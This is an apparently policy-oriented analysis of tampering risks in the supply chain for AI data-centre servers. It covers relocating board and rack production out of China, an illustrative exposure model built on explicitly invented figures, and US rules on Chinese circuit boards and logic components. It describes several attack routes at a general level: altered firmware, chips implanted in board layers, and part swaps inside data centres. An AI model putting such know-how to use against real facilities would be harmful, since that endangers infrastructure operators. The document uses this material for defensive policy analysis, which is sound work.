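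Final assembly offers the best access for tampering with firmware, but not for adding implants. Even for firmware, this depends on how the server maker set up the BMC. If the BMC verifies signatures, a dishonest builder can't load its own code and has to use something like a genuine older version with a known flaw.

### What a new address changes

Moving final assembly can only remove Chinese access that existed before the move, and there may have been little during final assembly of Nvidia's racks. Wistron describes its Texas plant as an expansion "from Taiwan to the United States" in an announcement carried by I-Connect007. Taiwan is still central to the work. Nvidia says that more than a million components from 25 factory sites come together there for Vera Rubin racks.

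Moving final assembly from Taiwan to Texas still has some security value. It eliminates a long journey during which someone could open the finished machine's crate, and it makes the plant harder for Chinese agents in Taiwan to reach. But it doesn't move any work out of factories in China.

Moving final assembly reduces the exposure more for servers previously assembled in mainland China. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. A plant manager in Suzhou would find it very hard to refuse a request for such help, while a manager in Fort Worth could report it to the FBI.

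Assembling servers in Texas does not guarantee that the staff are honest. Wistron's plant there had created more than 500 jobs by July and planned to reach 1,000 by the end of the year, which is a lot of people to vet quickly.

Someone could also attack the plant's equipment from abroad. Nvidia says that sensors in Wistron's factories feed a shared software platform, which lets managers "monitor and manage operations from anywhere". Nvidia's examples, such as adjusting energy use and test schedules, are harmless. But if the platform's network also reached the machines that place parts or load firmware, an intruder could interfere with production in Texas remotely.

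Moving final assembly also does not prevent firmware from being altered at the company that writes it, before that company signs it. A factory in Texas would load the altered firmware just as one in Shenzhen would.

### Victory Giant in Thailand and Vietnam

Production that moves out of China can also remain under Chinese control. Nikkei Asia's *Thailand carves out a less-glamorous AI niche* describes Victory Giant as Nvidia's leading supplier of boards for AI servers. The Chinese company bought its first Thai factory from the Taiwanese firm APCB in 2024, and by September 2025 it was moving machines into a second, in Ayutthaya. It also broke ground on a $260 million plant in Bac Ninh, Vietnam, in March 2025, and I-Connect007 (2026) expected production there to start in the last quarter of 2026.

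Nearly 60 board makers from China and Taiwan set up in Thailand in less than three years, according to Nikkei Asia, and many brought their suppliers. A manager at Zhuhai Henger, a Chinese equipment maker, told Nikkei that Victory Giant was likely to order about 100 more machines for Thailand and Vietnam. Thai factories also compete for Chinese-speaking engineers, and companies offer generous packages to get staff from China and Taiwan to relocate.

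A buyer therefore has to ask who can give orders at a factory as well as where it is.

| Factory | Can Chinese officials walk in? | Does a Chinese head office appoint the managers? |
|---|---|---|
| Victory Giant, Guangdong | Yes | Yes |
| Compeq, Chongqing | Yes | No; the owner is Taiwanese |
| Victory Giant, Ayutthaya | No | Yes |
| Wistron, Fort Worth | No | No |

How much making the boards in Thailand reduces the exposure depends on the kind of tampering. The easiest way for a bare-board factory to tamper is to change the customer's design files, which an engineer can do in any office. If Victory Giant prepares the files in Guangdong and sends them to Ayutthaya, making the boards in Thailand would not prevent such a change. Head office could also order thinner plating, and the local staff might take it for ordinary cost-cutting.

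Burying a chip between the board's layers, however, requires several people to do unusual work on the factory floor. In Thailand, some of them would be local employees whom Beijing has little power to threaten, and the customer's auditors could visit without worrying about Chinese restrictions. The company could send a trusted team from China, but that would involve more people and create more travel records. The move therefore makes this attack harder but has almost no effect on the simpler ones.

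The origin label also gives little information about who made the boards. Nikkei reports that plants in Vietnam, India and elsewhere build boards from Thailand into products for the United States. A server could reach Texas with boards from a Chinese-owned factory and no mention of China in its shipping documents.

### What remains, and whether attackers can shift to it

Wistron will make processor boards in Fort Worth, but only 36 of the 180 or more boards in a Rubin rack's compute trays are such boards. The management module and the network module that carries the BMC are separate boards, and the announcements for Fort Worth mention neither. If a factory in China mounts the parts on those two modules, a spy's best opportunity for an implant is still in China, even if the processor boards, trays and rack all come from Texas.

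The other tiers of the Chinese supply chain are mostly less useful to a spy than final assembly. This is much less true for sabotage, because a bad power module or a thinly plated board will do just as much damage in a rack assembled in Houston as in one assembled in China.

Whether attackers can shift to another stage of production depends on what they have already invested in. Someone who has bribed a technician at an assembly plant can't move that technician to a glass-cloth factory. But a team that has written malicious BMC firmware could use it, with fairly small changes, at the board-mounting stage or at the company that supplies the firmware. Board mounting is the obvious substitute for final assembly because the two stages require many of the same skills.

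An intelligence service could also tamper with servers at the data centre instead of at the factories. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn about shared facilities, where several companies rent racks in the same building and short-term contractors constantly swap servers. A contractor could replace an ordinary part with an altered one, which Shah and Feldman say is possible anywhere but easier overseas. Shared facilities hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so this risk matters more for some AI companies than for others.

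If final assembly moves but components are still mounted on the circuit boards in China, attackers can shift to that step. Once mounting has moved too, spying through Chinese factories becomes much harder, and a sensible attacker would probably turn to hacking or to people inside the data centre.

### A model with invented figures

A simple calculation shows how much the value of relocation depends on where the risk was to begin with. Let e be the chance that a given stage adds tampering to an order of servers and nobody notices. The chance that the stage leaves the order clean is 1 − e. If the stages are independent, multiplying these chances gives the probability that the whole order is clean, so

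total exposure = 1 − Π(1 − e)

where Π means "multiply over all stages". All the figures below are invented. Case A puts most of the risk in final assembly, and Case B puts most of it in the bare board.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare board | 0.1% | 2% |
| Board mounting | 1% | 1% |
| Final assembly | 2% | 0.1% |
| Passive parts | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| **Total exposure** | **3.09%** | **3.09%** |
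| Total if final assembly falls to a tenth | 1.31% | 3.00% |
| Total if mounting falls to a tenth as well | 0.41% | 2.12% |
| Total if only the bare board falls to a tenth | 3.00% | 1.31% |

For Case A, the first total is 1 − (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.9999), or 3.09%. Both buyers start with the same total risk, and both move final assembly to a much safer place. The same move removes 58% of the exposure in Case A but less than 3% in Case B.

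Moving final assembly out of China does more to reduce the risk of spying than the risk of sabotage meant only to cause a run of breakdowns. Spying depends on firmware and knowledge of the buyer, which come together late in production, whereas a saboteur could still cause breakdowns through Chinese boards and components. People who disagree about relocation may have different attacks in mind.

The cut to a tenth assumes the old plant was badly exposed. Suppose instead the plant was in Taiwan and its chance in Case A was already 0.2%, so the total was 1.31% before any move. Cutting the chance at final assembly to a tenth, or 0.02%, lowers the total only to 1.13%.

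The assumption that the stages are independent is doubtful, because one company or government may control several of them. Suppose a single group controls both mounting and final assembly in Case A, and every order it tampers with at mounting it also tampers with at final assembly. The total risk is then 2.11% instead of 3.09%. Making final assembly safer lowers it to 1.11%, a reduction of about 47%.

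Some attacks also require tampering at two stages, which the formula doesn't account for. A fabricator might prepare the copper for a chip that a mounting factory then adds. If the two acted independently at the rates in Case A, the chance that both tampered with the same order would be 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. If one group controlled both, the chance could be as high as 0.1%, a hundred times greater. Moving either stage out of that group's reach would stop the attack, so relocation can reduce the exposure more than the formula indicates.

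The other assumption is that the attacker carries on as before at the remaining stages. Suppose that in Case A the attacker responds to the loss of final assembly by trying harder at mounting, and the chance there rises from 1% to 2%. The total is then 2.30%, and relocation achieves less than half of the expected reduction. If the chance at mounting rose to about 2.8%, relocation would not reduce the total at all. This is one reason to move mounting and final assembly together.

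### The case for moving the deeper tiers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that governments identify the key data-centre components that now come from China and shift their supply to more trusted places. Its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. The recommendation goes well beyond circuit boards, since the report's examples of hardware that someone could tamper with before installation include cables, cooling and power systems.

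IAPS wants the US Commerce Department to map these supply chains with the homeland security and defence departments. Commerce would then discourage Chinese sourcing at home with a rule on foreign technology and abroad with conditions on exports. The export conditions are clever because foreign data centres often need the US government's permission to buy American AI chips, and the government could make that permission depend on where their other equipment comes from.

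IAPS gives two reasons for the shift. Chinese components leave data centres open to tampering, and an adversary could cut off their supply. A government worried about a cut-off might start with the most concentrated materials, while one worried about tampering would start with mounting and power modules. Mapping the supply chain first is sensible because a buyer who doesn't know where its exposure lies can't tell whether it is in Case A or Case B. IAPS accepts that products made outside China "may also be susceptible", so it doesn't treat relocation as a complete defence.

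Cost is the most obvious objection to making the boards outside China, and probably the weakest for AI servers. I-Connect007 quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that boards cost about 20% more to make in Thailand than in mainland China. One Chinese executive told Nikkei that staff costs in Thailand were about three times as high after allowing for efficiency and incentives. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts the price of a GB300 rack at $4 million. If bare boards made up 3% of that, an invented share, a 20% premium would add $24,000, or 0.6% of the price. Makers of cheaper electronics may not be willing to pay the premium, but I-Connect007 says that Nvidia and Amazon already are.

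Capacity is a more serious problem. Goldman Sachs projects that the market for AI server boards will grow from about $3 billion in 2024 to more than $25 billion by 2027, so a new factory outside China may only meet new demand. The Taiwanese firm Gold Circuit Electronics, which makes boards for Nvidia's switch trays, was already running its first Thai plant at full capacity in 2025. Many newcomers had built only one or two production lines, and they imported most of their equipment and all of their high-end materials.

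Raw materials are poorly suited to spying, so a buyer concerned only with tampering can leave most of the upstream tiers where they are. That is much less work than moving the whole supply chain.

The time it takes to set up production elsewhere varies by tier of the supply chain. Wistron bought its Fort Worth buildings in the summer of 2025 and was mass-producing boards a year later, according to Dallas Innovates' *NVIDIA, Wistron Kick Off Start of AI Supercomputer Factory in Fort Worth*. Victory Giant planned for more than a year and a half between groundbreaking and production in Vietnam, even though it already knew how to make the product. Training people takes longer. Suppliers told Nikkei that Thailand's cluster of board makers would need years to become stably profitable, and one compared it to China's industry 20 or 30 years ago.

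A buyer rushing to leave China might also create new risks by hiring subcontractors it has barely checked, or by accepting a Chinese-owned plant in Thailand because the paperwork looks better.

A cloud company could avoid much of the cost and delay by starting with its own management module. A Rubin rack needs half as many of these modules as processor boards, and the modules are far easier to make. The company therefore has a much wider choice of fabricators, including American ones such as TTM, which opened a $200 million plant in Malaysia in 2024. Mounting parts on the boards could also move to Texas, where Foxlink, a Taiwanese firm, plans to do this work near Wistron's site in Fort Worth.

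## How American rules decide which Chinese parts count

Cloud companies can choose which boards to move out of China first, but a federal law, 10 U.S.C. 4873, bars the Pentagon from buying certain circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from January 1, 2027. Whether the law covers a board depends mainly on where the board comes from and what system it goes into. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the sale of electronic devices that emit radio waves, instead considers who made a part and whether it contains logic. One rule can therefore prohibit a component that the other does not restrict.

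### The Pentagon's ban on Chinese boards

The ban applies to bare, unfinished and assembled boards. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* limits it to boards in electronic devices that help to route, connect, transmit or secure data and that commonly connect to a network. An AI server fits that description fairly well. Because the law describes the device rather than the board, the ban seems to cover every board in the server, including the small one in a power module. It doesn't cover loose capacitors and connectors, because they aren't boards. The law doesn't mention chip substrates.

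Congress originally set a start date of January 1, 2023, and told the Pentagon to issue regulations by May 2022. Before the end of 2021, Congress moved the start to 2027 and dropped the deadline for regulations. The Pentagon did not publish an advance notice until July 2, 2026, when it asked for comments on a rule it has not yet proposed.

The notice favours a geographic test. Wiley's *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Pentagon intends to focus on where the bare board was fabricated. That could leave a gap at the next stage, mounting the chips, which is more useful to a spy than fabrication. If a Taiwanese factory makes a bare management board and a factory in Suzhou mounts the chips on it, the law should apply because it covers assembled boards, but a rule based only on where the bare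 board was fabricated might not.

The notice also describes the banned suppliers as companies "located in or controlled by" one of the four countries. It is unclear whether a private company such as Victory Giant, which has its head office in Guangdong, is "controlled by" China. If the Pentagon decides that it isn't, any boards the company makes in Thailand would probably be acceptable.

The ban is unlikely to affect any purchase on January 1, because by law it applies only to contracts signed after the Pentagon issues a final rule. The Pentagon would normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it first. Comments on the notice closed on August 31, and no proposed rule seems to have followed by early December.

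### The same server in an office and in a weapon

Suppose that after the final rule takes effect, the Pentagon buys two identical commercial AI servers with circuit boards from Guangdong. It uses one to answer staff questions about payroll and the other to identify targets for a missile battery.

The ban would not normally cover the payroll server. The law covers a commercial product only if it is part of a "defense security system" or of another system that the contract identifies as sensitive for national security. A defense security system is one used for military command, weapons or missions, and the definition excludes routine office work. *DoD Seeks Feedback on 9 Areas in the PCB Acquisition Restrictions ANPR* (2026), by Redstone GCI, a consultancy for government contractors, makes the same distinction using the example of a computer monitor, which could contain a Chinese board in an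 unclassified office but not in a major weapon system.

The missile battery's server would fall under the ban unless the Pentagon used its power to exempt commercial products. To qualify, a contractor must meet security standards and either agree to protect the product from tampering or have component-tracing procedures that satisfy the Pentagon. Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) predicts that officials will settle the limits of this exemption contract by contract, which leaves suppliers unsure what they may sell.

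Sorting servers by use makes sense if the main concern is that a weapon will fail. It works less well against spying, because an attacker who controls an office server may be able to reach other machines on its network. The law also treats logistics as routine, although an enemy would want to disable the servers that schedule fuel and ammunition. The Pentagon can close this gap by designating such a system as sensitive in the contract, but only if someone recognizes the need before the purchase.

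A separate ban on chips could still apply to an office server. In February 2026 the FAR Council (2026), which writes federal purchasing rules, proposed barring agencies from buying certain products that contain semiconductors from suppliers Congress has restricted. The ban is due to start on December 23, 2027.

Neither ban applies to an AI company that buys servers for its own use, even though the weights of its best model may be worth far more to a spy than anything on a payroll server.

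### What a waiver would require

The Pentagon may waive the board ban if the waiver raises no significant concern about counterfeits, quality or unauthorised access, it is necessary for national security, and no other country can supply a suitable board in time at a reasonable cost. A contractor can't argue that other boards cost too much compared with Chinese ones, because the law excludes price comparisons with non-market economies.

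The July notice would add four requirements based largely on industry standards.

| Requirement | What the contractor must provide | Value against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 20243 | A certificate for the company's supply chain practices | Indirect; it covers procedures, not individual boards |
| IPC-1782, level 3 or 4 | Records of the base materials and the machines that made the board | Helps to trace a bad batch, but a dishonest factory could falsify its entries |
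| IPC-1791 | Independent tests by a trusted assembler in the United States or an allied country, or by a Pentagon laboratory | The best chance of finding an alteration |
| Protection of design data | Controls on who can see the design files | Keeps outsiders away from the files, but not the fabricator |

The independent tests matter most, although they have the same limits as any other inspection. If the trusted assembler has financial ties to the contractor, a Pentagon laboratory must check its work. Contractors would also have to keep the inspection images for at least ten years, so if someone discovered an implant in 2032, investigators could look for it in images of boards delivered in 2028.

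The requirement to protect design data is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a waiver, which is to let a factory in one of the four countries make the board. The factory needs an image of every layer, but according to the notice, factories in those countries "cannot legally or practically guarantee" the protection of sensitive data. The Pentagon has asked industry how to solve this. A contractor could remove signal names and split the work between factories, but a fabricator would still have the files it needs to alter the copper.

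Industry objects mostly to the paperwork. Crowell & Moring warns that suppliers at every tier would bear some of the burden, including makers of commercial parts that might end up in a military system. A contractor selling one Rubin rack for a weapon would need to know where at least 180 boards came from, and Nvidia's suppliers may see little reason to keep special records for such a small customer. The Pentagon also asks whether makers of standard boards could keep the IPC-1782 records "without causing severe economic disruption".

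The Pentagon estimates that getting certified under IPC-1791 takes 8 to 16 months, so an assembler that applied when comments closed might wait until the end of 2027 for certification. Redstone GCI expects waivers to be "few and far between".

The China.org.cn commentary makes the main Chinese objection, that there is no evidence of tampering. The Pentagon's best answer is that a military buyer has reason to avoid an adversary's factories before anyone finds tampering. That justifies some precautions, but it doesn't explain why the notice focuses on fabrication.

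### The FCC's test for logic

On July 22, 2026, all three FCC commissioners voted to stop authorising new devices that contain certain components from companies on the Covered List. The list covers communications equipment and services that American security officials consider an unacceptable risk. Chinese manufacturers on it include Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera.

The FCC decides whether to authorise a device containing a listed company's parts by considering whether it would authorise the device if that company had made all of it. For example, if it would refuse a Huawei security camera, it will now also refuse another company's camera that contains a Huawei chip. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) calls the banned parts "smart" components.

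The full order, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), calls the parts it covers "logic-bearing hardware components". The main test is whether a part uses digital techniques and generates and uses timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second (9 kilohertz). The FCC chose that threshold because its radio interference rules start at that frequency. The exact number makes little difference to security, since even the slow management wires in a server normally run much faster.

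Most parts of an AI server are easy to classify under this definition. The order excludes simple resistors, capacitors, inductors, cables and connectors, and it names BMCs as parts that contain logic. An assembled board with a processor would count as a sub-assembly. A power module with a digital controller should count as well, but an analogue voltage regulator shouldn't, however fast it switches. The identification chip in a cable is harder to classify because it usually runs on a timing signal from the server instead of generating its own. The FCC has told its engineering office to answer such questions.

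Bare boards almost certainly don't count, because a board without chips generates no timing signals. There is some doubt because the order summarises a comment in which Hudson Institute scholars David Feith and Michael Sobolik include printed circuit boards among logic-bearing components. They may have meant assembled boards. The FCC neither adopts nor corrects their list.

The FCC singles out logic because logic can follow instructions, accept new firmware and stay dormant until a signal arrives. This is a sensible way to sort parts by their usefulness for spying, but it works less well for sabotage, which doesn't require logic. The FCC has also proposed banning every component from a listed company, and has asked whether it has the legal power to include screws and nails.

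The bigger limitation is that the rule applies only to listed companies. These are mostly makers of telecommunications equipment, cameras and drones, so a management board from an unlisted factory in Shenzhen could still go into a new device. The FCC considered covering every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction but found too little support in the comments. It expects the rule to cause little disruption because listed companies have a comparatively small share of the American component market. For the same reason, the rule will remove few Chinese parts from AI servers.

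The table compares how the two rules treat parts, which are made in China unless otherwise noted. The Pentagon column assumes a private Chinese company and a server that goes into a weapon without a waiver or exemption. The FCC column assumes a listed company and a new device that the FCC wouldn't authorise if that company had made it.

| Part | Pentagon's ban | FCC's component rule |
|---|---|---|
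| Bare board made in China | Barred | Allowed |
| Bare board made in Thailand | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Taiwanese bare board with chips mounted in China | Unclear | Barred |
| Capacitor | Allowed | Allowed |
| Power module with a digital controller | Barred because of its circuit board | Barred |
| Optical transceiver | Barred because of its circuit board | Barred |

Trade groups objected that the FCC's category was too vague. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, also argued that many logic chips have nothing to do with users' data. The FCC replied that hidden logic in such a chip could still disrupt communications, for example by causing power spikes. Its detailed definition addresses much of the complaint about vagueness, though some doubt seems to remain, as with the cable's identification chip.

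Hikvision argued that tracing the origin of components would be unworkable. The FCC answered that many manufacturers already keep a hardware bill of materials, a list of a product's parts and their sources. Hikvision partly won an earlier challenge to the FCC in 2024, when a federal appeals court found the agency's definition of "critical infrastructure" too broad and sent it back to the agency. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times attributed the component rule to fear of competition.

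### Whether servers need FCC authorisation

Commercial servers generally need FCC authorisation because their digital circuits emit radio waves that could interfere with other equipment. The manufacturer can usually test the server and issue a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, a statement that the product meets the rules, without applying for a certificate or filing anything with the FCC.

The component ban covers both certified products and those authorised in this way, but it is harder to enforce on the latter because the FCC has no register of the products that manufacturers declare. The agency decided in 1996 that it didn't need one. It now says it can't assume that laboratories are competent or follow the proper procedures, and it has proposed a public register.

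It is also uncertain whether the ban covers a whole AI server. The order limits the ban to components in communications equipment that needs FCC authorisation, and Huawei's entry on the Covered List is for telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. A network switch clearly fits these categories, and a network card probably does. The case for including a tray of GPUs is weaker, even though the tray contains network cards.

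The rule takes effect 30 days after official publication and applies only to new authorisations, so companies can keep importing and selling devices that are already authorised. Authorisations currently have no expiry date, though the FCC is considering a limit of perhaps ten years.

Another proposal, which could be more useful to a buyer worried about tampering, would require applicants for certification to name the maker of every component and where it was made, and to report changes within 30 days. Such a list could help a buyer learn who mounted the chips on a server's management module. The FCC estimates that preparing it could cost up to $10,000 per product, far less than the price of an AI rack. However, the rule would not cover most servers unless the FCC also applied it to products that manufacturers declare compliant themselves.

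### Optical transceivers

Unlike bare boards, the more complex optical transceivers (the modules that connect racks) would count as logic under the FCC's definition. But the Chinese maker InnoLight, which has about 27% of the market for data centre transceivers according to Electronics360, isn't on the Covered List. In June 2026 it appeared on a different American list, of businesses with alleged links to China's military, and it denied the allegation.

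The FCC has therefore considered a separate ban. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agency was drafting a ban on imports of Chinese-made transceivers and wanted it to take effect before the end of the year. Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) expects any such ban to depend on where the transceivers are produced, as the FCC's recent restrictions on foreign drones and consumer routers do.

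In September, Kwon (2026) reported in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* that the FCC had left transceivers out of its final rules on equipment authorisation. But in November the FCC was still considering a ban under a separate proposal, and Microsoft was lobbying against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*.

Industry's main objection is that there aren't enough alternatives. Kwon cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that Chinese companies accounted for about two-thirds of the world's transceiver shipments in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) warns in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that the big American cloud companies may bear the cost. One industry group said a ban could halt data centre construction. China has said it will respond if necessary.

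There is a reasonable security case for restricting transceivers because they run firmware, but place of production is a poor test for them. A ban based on where modules are made would exclude one assembled in China with firmware that an American company wrote and signed. It could also allow an InnoLight module assembled elsewhere with InnoLight's own firmware. I-Connect007 notes that it is unclear whether the proposal is aimed at Chinese companies, listed companies or factories in China.

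Two companies have suggested that the FCC consider who controls a device's firmware. Telit Cinterion, which makes communications modules, wants the agency to treat a company as a producer if it signs a device's firmware, controls its updates or holds its cryptographic keys. Eagle Electronics, an American module maker, wants an exemption for foreign designs when an American company has sole control over the firmware and an independent laboratory has checked the device. Each company would probably gain from its proposal. But either approach would suit transceivers and BMCs better than a test based on the factory's location, because it would depend on who could change what the device does.

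The Commerce Department drafted broader limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres, but the Trump administration reportedly shelved them in early 2026, before a planned meeting between the two countries' presidents. Unlike the Pentagon's ban, these limits could have applied directly to commercial AI companies. The department hasn't published the draft, so it is unclear whether the limits would have covered circuit boards.

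### Money for American boards

Congress is also considering subsidies. Bills such as the Protecting Circuit Boards and Substrates Act would give companies a 25% tax credit for buying American-made boards and provide $3 billion to help manufacturers expand. With the credit, a buyer would pay 75% of the price, so an American board could be priced up to a third higher than a foreign one without costing the buyer more.

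The amounts are small compared with the industry. If the United States makes 4% of the world's boards, its output is worth about $3.7 billion a year. A credit on all of that output would cost about $900 million a year before any new factory opened. Some of that money would go to customers, such as military contractors, that would have bought American boards anyway.

The subsidies address supply much more directly than tampering. More American factories would make it harder for China to cut off boards and would give the Pentagon somewhere else to buy them. They would also make some kinds of sabotage harder, since a Chinese manager couldn't order thinner plating at an American-owned plant. But the credit depends on where the board is made, and an American board could still go to China to have its chips mounted and firmware loaded, which is when the best opportunities for spying come.

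The Chinese complaint about protectionism is stronger against the subsidies than against the Pentagon's ban, because American board makers are lobbying for money that would go to them or their customers. The subsidies may still be a good idea, because the United States makes so few of the world's boards that it has good reason to want more capacity, even if nobody ever tampers with one.

Subsidies could also make the Pentagon's ban stricter in practice. A contractor can get a waiver only if no suitable board is available from another country at a reasonable cost, so each new American or allied factory would make that harder to show.
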